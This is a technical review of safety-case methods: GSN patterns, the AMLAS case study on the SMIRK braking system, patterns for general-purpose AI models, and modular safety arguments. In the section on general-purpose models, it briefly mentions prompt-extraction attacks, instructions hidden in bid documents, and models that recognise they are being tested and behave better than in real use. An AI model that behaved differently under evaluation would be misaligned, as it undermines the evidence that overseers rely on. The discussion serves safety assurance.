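1. It reads the join point, which is the existing node where the new branch belongs. The first row has no join point, so it starts a new argument.
2. It goes through the columns from left to right. Their order must follow the pattern from the top down.
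3. For each value, it copies any boilerplate between the previous node and the new one, unless this row has already produced that boilerplate. Boilerplate in a repeated part appears once per copy.
4. It creates a node with the value in the blank and connects it to its parent.
5. It records the new node, so that later values in the row attach to the right copy.

The first row produces the top goal, the assumption, the justification, the strategy and the whole branch for missed or late braking. The other two rows each add a goal with its context and evidence. The finished argument makes these claims:

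- The braking system produces fewer than one hazardous behaviour per 10⁹ hours.
- Missed or late braking occurs less often than 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour (fault tree 1).
- Braking without cause occurs less often than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour (fault tree 2).
- Releasing the brakes mid-stop occurs less often than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour (fault tree 3).

Denney and Pai's correctness theorem applies when the pattern meets their conditions and the table complies with the pattern. In a compliant table, every value has the right type, the number of values at each point is within the allowed range, and each value has a parent to attach to. The theorem guarantees that the output is part of an argument the pattern permits, and that it is a complete argument if the table also supplies every value the pattern requires. The 2013 paper stated without proof that any compliant table produces a complete argument.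 The 2015 report corrects this claim and sketches a proof.

The difference matters because the algorithm leaves out any node that has no value in the table. Without fault tree 3, the argument would still contain the claim that the system rarely releases the brakes mid-stop, but no evidence would support it. If the whole third row were missing, the hazard would not appear in the argument at all. Denney and Pai mention that the algorithm could instead keep empty nodes and mark them as unfilled. That seems safer, although it would reveal only the missing fault tree, not the missing hazard.

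The AdvoCATE software labels each node with the pattern and the value that produced it. Engineers who discover a faulty pattern can use these labels to find the arguments built from it, which they could not do with pasted text. The 2021 version of GSN adopted tables, so an author can draw a repeated argument once as a "template" and refer to a table of values instead of drawing every copy.

### Five building blocks and their side conditions

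A pattern can span many levels of an argument, which makes it hard to state everything that must be true for the pattern to work. CAE has smaller reusable units that each cover a single step. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derived them from an analysis of real cases. The units are the five kinds of step that Assurance 2.0 allows, and each depends on a side condition. The examples below are from the braking system.

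| Block | Example | Side condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition: split a claim into parts | Replace the claim about all hazardous behaviour with a claim about each hazard | The list of hazards is complete, and the limits add up to no more than the total |
| Substitution: replace a claim with one about something equivalent | Show that the camera network works on a development computer instead of on the car's own chip | The network behaves the same way on both, in every respect that matters to the claim |
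| Concretion: make a vague claim precise | Replace "acceptably safe" with "fewer than one hazardous behaviour per 10⁹ hours" | A system that meets this limit really is acceptably safe |
| Calculation: work out one quantity from others | Add up the delays of the camera network, the controller and the brakes to get the total reaction time | The components run one after another, and the sum leaves out no delay |
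| Evidence incorporation: support a claim directly with evidence | Cite a report for the claim that the network found 99.85% of the pedestrians in the test images | The report is accurate and describes the version of the network in the car |

Authors do not always write these conditions down. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits them to save space, but notes that a real safety case would have to state and justify them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) allows a decomposition without a side-claim if the subclaims logically imply the parent. This exception is sound, but it rarely helps with hazards, because the list of hazards may be incomplete.

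The blocks also show that the braking pattern skips a step when it goes straight from a fault tree to the claim that a hazard is rare. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) would add a substitution from the calculated rate to the rate on the road, with the side condition that the fault tree includes every important cause and uses realistic failure rates. For a camera network, that condition is much harder to justify than the calculation.

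Like Rueß and Burton, Bloomfield and Rushby want a library of arguments, which experts would ideally certify in advance. They call each entry a theory. A theory explains an assurance method or a type of subsystem and includes an argument with blanks. Engineers could copy the filled-in argument into their safety case or refer to it, much as a program calls a subroutine. Bloomfield and Rushby think standards bodies should publish theories instead of guidelines.

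### What correct instantiation leaves open

The algorithm copies the justification that the limits add up to no more than 10⁻⁹, but it never adds them up. If the engineers had kept the earlier limits of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the first two hazards and added a third row with 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. The table would still comply with the pattern, and the algorithm would produce a well-formed argument with a false justification. Software could easily check the sum if the pattern included it as a constraint, and Denney and Pai suggest adding constraints to patterns in future work.

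No such check can establish that the hazard log is complete. Hawkins and Kelly's top-level pattern also assumes that engineers have identified all the hazards, and they accept this assumption only if another part of the safety case demonstrates it. They treat the narrower question of whether engineers have found every way the software could contribute to a hazard as a claim that needs its own argument. Elsewhere in the catalogue, they warn that replacing such a claim with an assumption would greatly reduce assurance. The notation permits either, so an author short of time can assume a difficult claim instead of supporting it and still have a well-formed argument.

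The types on the blanks do not catch many of these errors. They would stop an engineer from entering a rate where the pattern needs a hazard, but a fault tree for last year's controller would pass because it is still an analysis. The algorithm also does not check whether the pattern suits the system, because the conditions for using it are in the written description. An engineer who ignores that description can misuse a pattern as easily as pasted text.

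Denney and Pai expect automation to free reviewers for such questions. Reviewers could look for fallacies in the small abstract pattern instead of in every large argument made from it, and spend the time saved on the evidence. This is plausible for structural flaws, which are the same in every copy, but reviewers must still check each system's premises separately. Denney and Pai anticipate better assurance and less effort, but they did not measure either. Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, found 92 studies of patterns from two decades. They also cite Graydon's survey of twenty studies proposing formal assurance arguments, many of which only speculated about the advantages of formalism.

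## Patterns for machine-learning components and general-purpose models

The fault trees in the braking argument need a failure rate for the camera network, but the hazard pattern doesn't show how to justify one. Patterns for machine learning add the missing claims about training data, learning and testing. Patterns for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are harder to write because nobody can list in advance everything people will use the model for.

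### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a learned component alongside the component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with its own GSN pattern. It is intended mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use, such as the camera network.

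| Stage | Claim it adds | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers assigned to it | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component |
| 2. Requirements | The detailed requirements for the model preserve the intent of the assigned ones | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and testing the model are sufficient | A justification of the data requirements, and checks of the data against them |
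| 4. Learning | The developers chose a suitable model and settings, and it passes their own tests | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development | Independent tests or formal proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The component meets its requirements inside the system and continues to do so in use | Integration tests, a log of known errors, and monitoring |

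In the scoping stage, engineers might require the camera network to detect pedestrians near a crossing and locate them correctly from 50 metres away. They may set a less demanding requirement if the conventional fallback can compensate for some misses. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the assigned requirements are right and leave the justification to the safety case for the whole car.

A neural network outputs boxes around parts of an image, so engineers must translate "correct position" into something measurable. The guidance gives the example of a box no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, which is the ability to cope with inputs somewhat different from the training data. They should also reflect the consequences of errors, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is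 more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph.

The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is difficult because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to cover. A system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations. A systematic check can reveal that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning, and the team must then explain why this gap is harmless. But such a check can find a shortage of rainy nights only if someone has listed rain and darkness among the conditions.

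Accuracy depends heavily on the people who label the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists settled disagreements about labels together instead of by majority vote.

The verification data should include realistic cases that are likely to make the model fail. The people who collect them must hide the details from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass those cases without fixing the general weakness. After a failed test, the team may have to revisit the data or even the requirements. The AMLAS argument includes each of these claims, but each team still has to decide how much data and testing is enough.

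### What happened when a team applied AMLAS to SMIRK

Borg and colleagues built the pedestrian braking system SMIRK together with its safety case. They believe this is the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. The safety case was large even for this simple setting, containing all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes.

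When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A filter then compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks unfamiliar, to stop the car from braking for things that are not pedestrians. If the image passes the filter and some simple sanity checks, the car brakes at full power. Otherwise, SMIRK leaves the decision to the driver.

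The team had only eight simulated people, so it divided them among three data sets. The network trained on two men and a woman. The verification data contained a different woman, a child and a construction worker, so they tested whether the network recognises people it has not seen before. Engineers who had not worked on the network tested it on about 209,000 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With filter |
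|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on the filter. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets every requirement, but their specification says that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss. The measured failure rate was 2.3%, more than double the 1% this allows. Their conclusion is true only if the limit is 3%, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

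Misses within 50 metres were also about 18 times as common with the filter. Across all distances, the filter added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were images of the construction worker. The miss rate for him rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the rate for the woman stayed near 0.1%. The training data included nobody in work clothes, so the filter may have rejected him as unfamiliar.

This is a strong defeater for the requirement that SMIRK detect pedestrians whatever their appearance, especially because construction workers often stand in the road. The team's log of known errors covers children and partly hidden pedestrians but not this problem. The published results included the numbers, but no step in the argument required anyone to compare the filter's effect on different people.

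The limits also need more support. The team took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from a tolerable accident rate, and then checked that SMIRK worked acceptably with it. A miss in one image is not necessarily dangerous, because the camera takes ten images a second, but the safety case does not connect misses per image to collisions per hour.

To test the whole system, the team identified 2,430 combinations of conditions for scenarios with pedestrians and reduced them to 25 scenarios that covered every pair of conditions. This selection can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. Another 13 scenarios used geometric shapes instead of people. The team also repeated the scenarios with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape.

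SMIRK passed a pedestrian scenario if it started to brake, even if the car then hit the pedestrian. In two of the 25 scenarios, it braked and the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. Full braking for about a second should have reduced the speed much more, so the result suggests a fault in either SMIRK or the simulator. SMIRK met the requirement, which was about detection, but the system's purpose is to prevent or soften collisions.

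Borg and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. Little in the simulated scenes varied except the clouds, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The filter was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. They also did not analyse how well the safety case would transfer to a real car, where success with cubes and pyramids is very weak evidence about dogs or rubbish bags.

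### Four patterns for systems with unpredictable abilities

AMLAS suits a component with a defined task, while Lee and colleagues designed patterns for AI systems whose developers discover their abilities through testing. They first reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in them. A claim can be that a system is safe outright, safe compared with something else, safe within certain limits, or safe because it cannot do certain things. Arguments include comparisons, risk estimates, causal explanations and appeals to standards. Evidence includes tests, formal proofs and records of real use. The categories overlap on purpose, so they work better as a checklist of options than as a way to sort existing cases.

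The review found that many comparative claims relied on a baseline that was not shown to be safe. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring during use. The four patterns address these and other recurring problems.

| Pattern | Top claim | Form of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | The system is safe for certain tasks in a given context, under stated controls | Deduction from the controls, explanations of the hazards that testers found, and a statistical estimate of the remaining risk |
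| Marginal risk without ground truth | The system is at least as safe as a named alternative on stated measures | Comparison with the alternative, statistics on the difference, and a justification for choosing that alternative |
| Continuous evolution | The system remains acceptably safe after a given update | Deduction from the update procedure, comparison with the previous version, and statistics from monitoring |
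| Threshold comparison | The system meets all its stated safety thresholds in a given context | Deduction from the thresholds to measurable properties, statistics for combining results, and a justification of priorities |

Discovery-driven evaluation is weakest when it generalizes from the hazards testers found to hazards they didn't find. Suppose testers get an assistant to reveal its confidential instructions, the developers add a filter, and the leak rate falls below the threshold. The new rate applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. The developers may also have misunderstood why the leak happened, in which case the filter could block one route and leave others open. Lee and colleagues note that reasoning from a failure to its most plausible cause is prone to confirmation bias.

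The marginal-risk pattern compares a new system with the existing one, so showing that the new system is no worse gives little assurance if the existing one was bad. Lee and colleagues intend the pattern for situations where there is no agreed correct answer, or where nobody rigorously checked the existing system. The pattern also relies on indirect measures, such as how consistent a system's answers are, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

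The weak point of the continuous-evolution pattern is its premise that tests found "no statistically significant degradation". A test with too few trials can miss a real decline. If the old version fails in 10 of 1,000 trials and the new one in 16, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the measured failure rate is 60% higher. Developers should instead have to show that any increase in the failure rate is below a limit they set in advance. They should also compare each version with a fixed baseline, because a series of small declines can add up. The pattern covers only part of the problem of revising a safety case after an update.

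A system can meet every threshold and still be dangerous if the thresholds measure the wrong things. For example, the computing power used to train a model is only loosely related to the harm it can do. Combining results may also hide a bad score on one measure behind a very good score on another. Lee and colleagues ask developers to choose the method of combination in advance, which prevents them from picking a favourable one later but does not ensure that the method they chose is sound.

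A real safety case may need several patterns. For a customer service chatbot, developers could use discovery-driven evaluation to address newly found hazards, marginal risk to compare the chatbot with human staff, and continuous evolution to cover updates.

### A model that replaces one of two reviewers

Lee and colleagues applied the marginal-risk pattern to a pilot system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently and resolve their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, the language model GPT-4o replaces one of the two and receives the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt. The developers did not train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with human reviewers simply by imitating earlier ones.

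There is no definitive correct score for a bid. The top claim is therefore that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. The marginal risk is

MR = ΔR = R(AI + human) − R(human + human),

where R covers nine dimensions, including reliability, fairness, privacy and cost. A negative value means that the new process has less risk.

The evaluation used 200 synthetic bids. The average inconsistency rate was 3.0% between the two human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and the model. The marginal risk on this one measure is therefore −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse than the old one and that the government can safely adopt it.

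The data do not support such a broad conclusion. If each bid counts as one independent trial, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to +3.1 points, so the new process could plausibly be twice as inconsistent as the old one.

The statistical test also departs from the pattern, which requires the difference between the two processes to be below a limit. Lee and colleagues instead compare the new process's own rate of 2.8% with a limit of 5%, without involving the human reviewers. Applying the 5% limit to the difference would not help much, because a process with an inconsistency rate of nearly 8% could then count as no worse than one with 3%.

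A deeper problem is that consistency does not guarantee quality. If both the model and the human favour well-written bids over good value, they will agree more often and make worse decisions. Two reviewers are useful partly because their disagreements expose mistakes, so less disagreement can be a bad sign. The model is also supposed to assist the human reviewer with assessments and justifications. If the human reads these before scoring a bid, the two will agree more often because their scores are no longer independent.

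The trial also measured fairness and the quality of justifications, but Lee and colleagues give figures only for inconsistency. Those figures support a much narrower claim, that on these synthetic bids the model and a human were about as consistent as two humans.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot assess every product people will build with it. The developer can instead argue that the model is unable to cause a certain harm, that safeguards adequately prevent that harm, or that the model will behave well despite being able to cause it.

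Inability to cause harm is easily confused with good behaviour. Lee and colleagues class arguments from both as "intrinsic". Their examples are a model that cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. The second model may still have the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker might extract it through prompting or further training. Evidence of refusals therefore supports a claim about how the model behaves under the conditions tested, but not a claim that it is unable to cause harm.

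Goemans and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument for hacking in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. The top claim is that a model lacks the hacking ability to pose an unacceptable risk. Developers identify ways the model could contribute to an attack, choose test tasks to represent them, and report how the model performs. The argument depends crucially on the assumption that a model that fails these tasks would also fail to help with real attacks.

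As with the braking tests, the strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that an incapable model fails a set of tasks 99% of the time. If testers use poor prompts and no tools, a capable model might also fail 40% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is only about 2.5. If they give the model good tools and plenty of attempts, a capable one might fail only 5% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 20. An inability case therefore needs evidence about the testers' effort as well as the model's score.

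Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument linking the two. That argument would have to explain why the test results rule out attacks nobody has seen before. Their broader complaint about missing evidence from development also applies to this template. For a dangerous ability, such evidence could include changes to the training process that limit what the model learns. AMLAS requires a comparable record of development for the camera network.

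The template now has mostly historical value for the leading models, because the strongest models of 2026 can find flaws in real software and write working attacks. A claim that they lack dangerous hacking ability would be false, and better tests would only make this clearer. The argument can still work for weaker models and for other abilities, but developers need to repeat the tests when they give a model new tools, which can give it new abilities. For a capable model, developers must argue that outside restrictions, such as limits on its tools and access, prevent it from causing harm.

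Unlike an inability argument, an argument from trustworthy behaviour can still hold as the model becomes more capable, but its evidence becomes harder to interpret. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy model would also behave well.

### The model's case inside the system's case

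A sound safety case for a model cannot establish that a product built on it is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by starting from the whole system in its setting, whether the AI in it is a narrow component or a general-purpose model, and making the case for the model one part of the case for the system. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists the BIG argument alongside AMLAS among recent methods for systems that use machine learning.

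For the contract reviews, a case of this kind would start from harms such as awarding a contract to an unsafe supplier or treating a bidder unfairly. The government would work out how the model could contribute to each harm and which errors the human reviewer would catch. It would then set requirements for the model, such as resistance to instructions that a bidder has hidden in a document. Even strong evidence from the developer that the model cannot build weapons would be irrelevant to this claim.

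The braking system has the same structure. The claim that the camera network detects pedestrians supports a claim about perception, which supports the claim that the car rarely brakes too late. AMLAS makes this connection in its scoping stage, where the case for the network assumes that the engineers assigned it the right requirements. The safety case for the car has to justify that assumption. Otherwise, both cases can look complete even though neither addresses it.

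General-purpose models make this division of work harder. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but not how each customer will use it, and customers usually cannot inspect the training. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records needs to know how often the summaries omit an allergy, but the developer may never have measured this. A general claim that the model is safe does not establish that rate, so the hospital must test the model on its own records or obtain the evidence from the developer.

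## Joining arguments into one safety case

A supplier that sells a camera network to a carmaker cannot write a complete safety case for it, because the supplier does not know the car's brakes and controller or the roads where the car will be driven. It can only deliver part of a case for the carmaker to build on. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, worked out how to write and join such parts, which he called modules.

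Traditionally, each function of an aircraft had its own computers. Kelly studied a newer design in which several functions share computers and engineers can move a function from one computer to another. A safety case for one fixed arrangement would be out of date after every move, and a case that covered every possible arrangement would cost too much. Kelly therefore wanted the modules of the safety case to match the parts of the system as closely as possible. Lee and colleagues similarly propose building a full safety case for AI as a network of reusable modules.

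### What a module's interface lists

Kelly's interface for a module has seven entries. The examples are for a supplier's camera module.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Objectives the module addresses | The camera network misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians |
| Evidence it presents | A test on labelled images, in which the network missed 0.1% |
| Context it defines | Paved roads, no snow or ice, up to 80 km/h, daylight |
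| Claims that still need support from some other module | The camera delivers sharp images |
| Claims that a named module supports | The car's chip runs the network exactly as the supplier's computer did (hardware module) |
| Evidence in a named module | An audit of the image labels (data module) |
| Context in a named module | The definition of "pedestrian" (braking module) |

A module's interface can leave out claims that matter only inside the module, but Kelly requires it to list all evidence and context, including assumptions, however deep in the argument they appear. Otherwise, someone could build on the module without knowing that it relies on an assumption that is false in the new system.

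Kelly's example of this danger is the Ariane 5 rocket. According to Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, the rocket's designers reused subsystems unchanged and did little extra testing. They overlooked that the processing platform had changed and how the subsystems would interact with the rest of the rocket.

### How one module supports another

In GSN, whoever writes the camera module marks a claim as public so that other modules can use it. Whoever writes the braking module then repeats the claim in an "away goal", a box that names the camera module as the source of the supporting argument. An away goal can also replace a justification that needs an argument of its own. For instance, Kelly argues that a system is safe because each of its functions is safe. This works only if the functions are independent, so an away goal points to a separate module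 containing the argument for their independence.

Two modules fit together if one supplies a claim that the other requires, and if their context and evidence are consistent. Kelly checks this in three steps:

1. Compare the claims that each module requires with the claims that the other supplies.
2. If any of them match, check that the context and evidence of the two modules are consistent.
3. Check that everything one module cites in the other really exists there.

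One claim may need support from several modules. Two modules may also support each other, as long as no claim ends up supporting itself. For example, the braking module could rely on the camera module for detection, while the camera module relies on the braking module's claim that hard braking does not interrupt the camera's power.

Kelly writes that engineers can join many modules two at a time, in any order. They must then check each new module against the combined context of the modules already joined, because modules that are compatible in pairs can still conflict as a group. Suppose the modules for the camera network, the lidar network and the controller each assume 40% of a shared processor's time. Any two of them fit, but all three together need 120%.

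### A join that fails at night

Suppose the braking module requires the claim that the camera network misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians, by day or night. The camera module supplies a similar claim, but its author tested the network only in daylight and recorded this in a context node. The two claims appear to match because both have the main text "The camera network misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians".

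The join requires B ⊆ C, where B is the set of conditions in which the braking module uses the claim and C is the set in which the camera module supports it. This condition fails because B includes night and C does not. The contexts do not contradict each other, since a car that drives by day and night also drives in daylight, so a reviewer who looks only for contradictions could still approve the join.

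The gap could be dangerous. If the network misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night, and 30% of encounters happen at night, its overall miss rate is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.37%, nearly twice the limit.

The carmaker could restrict the braking system to daylight, but then the system would no longer meet its top claim, which covers day and night. Instead, the supplier trains the network on night images and tests it on new ones. If the network now misses 0.3% of pedestrians at night and still 0.1% by day, the overall rate is 0.16%. The supplier adds the night test to the module's evidence and extends its context to day and night, which repairs the join. Changing the context alone would also satisfy the formal condition, but the network would miss as many pedestrians as before.

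Another possible repair is to rely on the camera by day and on the lidar at night, because a laser scanner provides its own light. This would split the braking module's claim in two and add a side-claim that the two modules together cover all hours of driving. The side-claim is false if the camera tests ended at sunset and the lidar tests began in complete darkness, because neither module covers dusk.

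Evidence can be even harder to compare than context. One module may contain a fault tree, while another lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. The two analyses may give different consequences for the same broken part. A calculation in one module may also treat the camera and the monitor as independent, while a wiring diagram in another shows that they share a power supply. Kelly admits that the consistency check is hard to carry out, even though it is easy to state.

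### Contracts and direct references

When two modules fit, Kelly recommends recording the agreement in a contract. For the repaired join, it would look like this:

| Part of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Modules | Braking module and camera module |
| Matched claim | The camera network misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians (required by braking, supplied by camera) |
| Context judged consistent | Day and night, paved roads, no snow or ice, up to 80 km/h |
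| Evidence judged consistent | Image tests by day and by night |
| References resolved | The camera module uses the braking module's definition of "pedestrian" |

An away goal is simpler than a contract, but it does not record that anyone compared the contexts. It also ties the braking module to one camera module. With a contract, the author of the braking module can leave out the supplier's name, so the carmaker can switch to another supplier that meets the same terms.

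Conmy and Bate use direct references where claims match and contracts where they almost match. In their example, one piece of software needs secure communication and another offers a particular method of securing it. The developers have to decide whether that method is secure enough, and the contract contains their argument. It therefore differs from a design contract, which describes a component's interface.

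The braking system could have a similar mismatch. Suppose the braking module requires the car to estimate a pedestrian's distance to within 10%. The camera module's claim is only that the network's box around the pedestrian is at most 10% too large in any dimension. The car can estimate distance from the height of the box, because a person twice as far away looks half as tall. A box that is 10% too tall makes the pedestrian seem about 9% too close, which is within the limit.

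But this calculation also depends on the pedestrian's real height. If the software assumes that everyone is 1.7 metres tall, it will calculate that a 1.1-metre-tall child standing 50 metres away is 77 metres away. The engineers cannot complete the contract unless they get the distance from another source, such as the lidar. A direct reference from one claim to the other would have hidden this problem.

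Conmy and Bate suggest that authors use similar wording and the same high-level strategies, so that claims are easier to match. This saves work but makes false matches more likely, as the daylight example shows. They warn that even a shared function such as braking involves very different hazards in trains, planes and cars.

Some mismatches occur often enough to justify a separate module. In one of Kelly's examples, the top-level argument uses the integrity levels of a British defence standard, while the software argument uses those of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. A module between them contains an argument that meeting a certain level in one scheme is sufficient for a certain level in the other. Engineers could reuse this module in later safety cases.

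### Joining patterns before filling them in

Engineers can also join patterns before filling in the blanks. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (Denney and Pai, 2018) describes two patterns for an unmanned aircraft called Swift. The hazard pattern starts from a hazard and ends with claims of the form "Safety requirement {requirement} holds". The requirements pattern starts from a claim of this form and ends with evidence. Because the claims are identical, engineers can attach the requirements pattern to the end of the hazard pattern and get an argument that runs from hazards to evidence. Denney and Pai call this sequential composition.

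Parallel composition combines patterns side by side. For example, the requirements pattern offers three ways to support a requirement: dividing it into smaller requirements, arguing from the requirements allocated to parts of the system, or verifying it directly. Engineers could draw each as a small pattern with the same top claim, then merge the three.

When engineers join three patterns end to end, the result is the same whichever join they make first. They generally cannot reverse the order of the patterns, because the claims would no longer match. Merging patterns side by side gives the same result in any order, but it can permit arguments that none of the original patterns allowed. For example, if one pattern requires one or two tests and another requires four or five, the smallest single range that covers both is one to five, which also allows three.

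In 2016, Denney and Pai gave pattern composition a formal basis and showed that complex patterns can always be built from simpler ones. A reviewer can therefore check a pattern with many loops and choices in smaller pieces. The result concerns the structure of patterns, and Denney and Pai place almost no restrictions on the text in the nodes, so it does not guarantee that the pieces are convincing arguments or that convincing pieces combine into a convincing argument. For example, two patterns can fit together as diagrams even if "holds" means "holds in simulation" in one and "holds on the road" in the other.

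### Modules and folded arguments in software

Denney and Pai formally define a module as ⟨N, l, t, d, →⟩. N, l and → are the nodes, labels and links, as in a pattern. A module adds d, its description, and t, which gives the target of each reference to another module. Software can check that every target exists and has the right type, and that references do not form a circle. These checks would not catch the daylight mistake, because the camera module does contain the claim that the braking module refers to.

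One safety argument covers a system that relies on ground radar to keep unmanned aircraft away from other air traffic. It has separate modules for detecting other aircraft, avoiding them, the hazards of the system itself, and each phase of flight. The avoidance module refers to the detection module for context, which makes explicit that avoidance depends on the radar.

Denney and Pai also let engineers fold part of an argument into a single node and unfold it when they need the details. This is useful for large arguments, such as one with over 2,000 nodes that their NASA colleagues generated from patterns for a model of a twin-engine aircraft. A folded node counts as unfinished if anything inside it is unfinished, so folding cannot make an incomplete argument look complete. But folding can hide justifications and assumptions, whereas Kelly wants a module's interface to list them all. Reviewers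 should therefore unfold an argument before they compare its context with that of another module. Denney and Pai had not yet combined folding with modules when they described the software.

### Sound modules in an unsafe car

The most serious objection to modules is that a system can be unsafe even if the argument for each of its parts is sound. Kelly agrees in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that safety is not a "sum of parts" property.

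Suppose the braking system detects a pedestrian and brakes hard. The front of the car dips, the camera points further down, and the camera network stops detecting the pedestrian. The controller then treats the road as clear and releases the brakes. The front of the car rises, the network detects the pedestrian again, and the car brakes again, but too late.

Every module in this example could be correct. Hard braking is rare enough that the network can still miss fewer than 0.2% of pedestrians overall. The controller responds correctly to every detection it receives, and the brakes work. The failure comes from a loop through the brakes, suspension, camera and controller, and no single module covers that loop.

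Kelly replies that a modular safety case can include extra modules about combinations and interactions. For the braking system, such a module could claim that the car keeps braking until it has stopped or the danger has passed. The engineers could change the controller so that it remembers a pedestrian for a few seconds after losing sight of them. Tests of the whole car, with the real camera and suspension, could then support the claim.

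This is a good reply to the objection that modular cases cannot deal with interactions at all, but somebody still has to think of each interaction. The braking system's five components form 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more. Twenty components would form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, too many to examine one by one.

Engineers can reduce the number by keeping components separate. Kelly notes that the better the actual system separates its components, the more independently authors can argue about them. On a shared computer, engineers can give each program its own memory and processor time, and use a module of the safety case to argue that this separation works. Separation of this kind would not prevent the braking failure, because the components affect each other through the car's movement.

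Kelly also warns that when several teams divide the work, each may assume another is responsible for a safety objective, so nobody addresses it. For example, the camera team could leave the effects of hard braking to the controller team, while the controller team expects the camera module to cover all driving conditions. Listing required claims in each interface helps only if at least one team realises that it needs the claim.

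Conmy and Bate point out that safety can also depend on a chain of components, where one causes a failure in another, a third detects it and a fourth limits the harm. An argument about such a chain needs information from all four modules, and the claims at each link may not match exactly.

Whole-car tests can reveal interactions nobody listed, but only in the situations the testers try. An interaction module therefore needs a side-claim that it covers every interaction that matters, which is as hard to support as the claim that the hazard log is complete.

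## Deriving what each component must guarantee

A carmaker that requires its camera network to miss at most 0.2% of pedestrians must justify that figure. Engineers can do so by working backwards from how safe the whole car must be to what each component must do.

### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is a set of conditions and G is what a component must guarantee whenever they all hold. If any of these conditions fails, the component can do anything without breaking the contract.

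Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, write contracts for a simplified emergency braking system that should never hit the car ahead:

- **Perception:** the estimated distance is within a given error of the true distance.
- **Control:** if the estimated distance is below a danger threshold for the current speed, the controller signals full braking.
- **Actuator:** full braking reduces the speed by a given amount.

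If engineers can prove that these contracts together keep the car from hitting the one ahead, they can check each component separately.

The camera network works only in situations it was built for, and the car stays in those situations only if the network works. This reasoning looks circular, but it is sound if each guarantee covers the next step in time. If the car starts in the safety envelope, and every cycle that begins in the envelope also ends there, the car never leaves it.

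### Working backwards from the safety envelope

The weakest precondition wp(f)(Q) is the set of all inputs from which f is sure to produce a result in Q. If f doubles a number and Q is "less than 10", the weakest precondition is "less than 5". The condition "less than 3" is also sufficient, but it needlessly excludes 4.

In Rueß and Burton's loop, perception turns the state of the road into a description, and the controller acts on that description to produce a new state. The requirement on perception follows in three steps:

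1. The loop stays in the safety envelope S if controller(perception(s)) is in S for every state s in S.
2. The controller's result is in S exactly when perception's output is in wp(controller)(S). The requirement is therefore perception(S) ⊆ wp(controller)(S).
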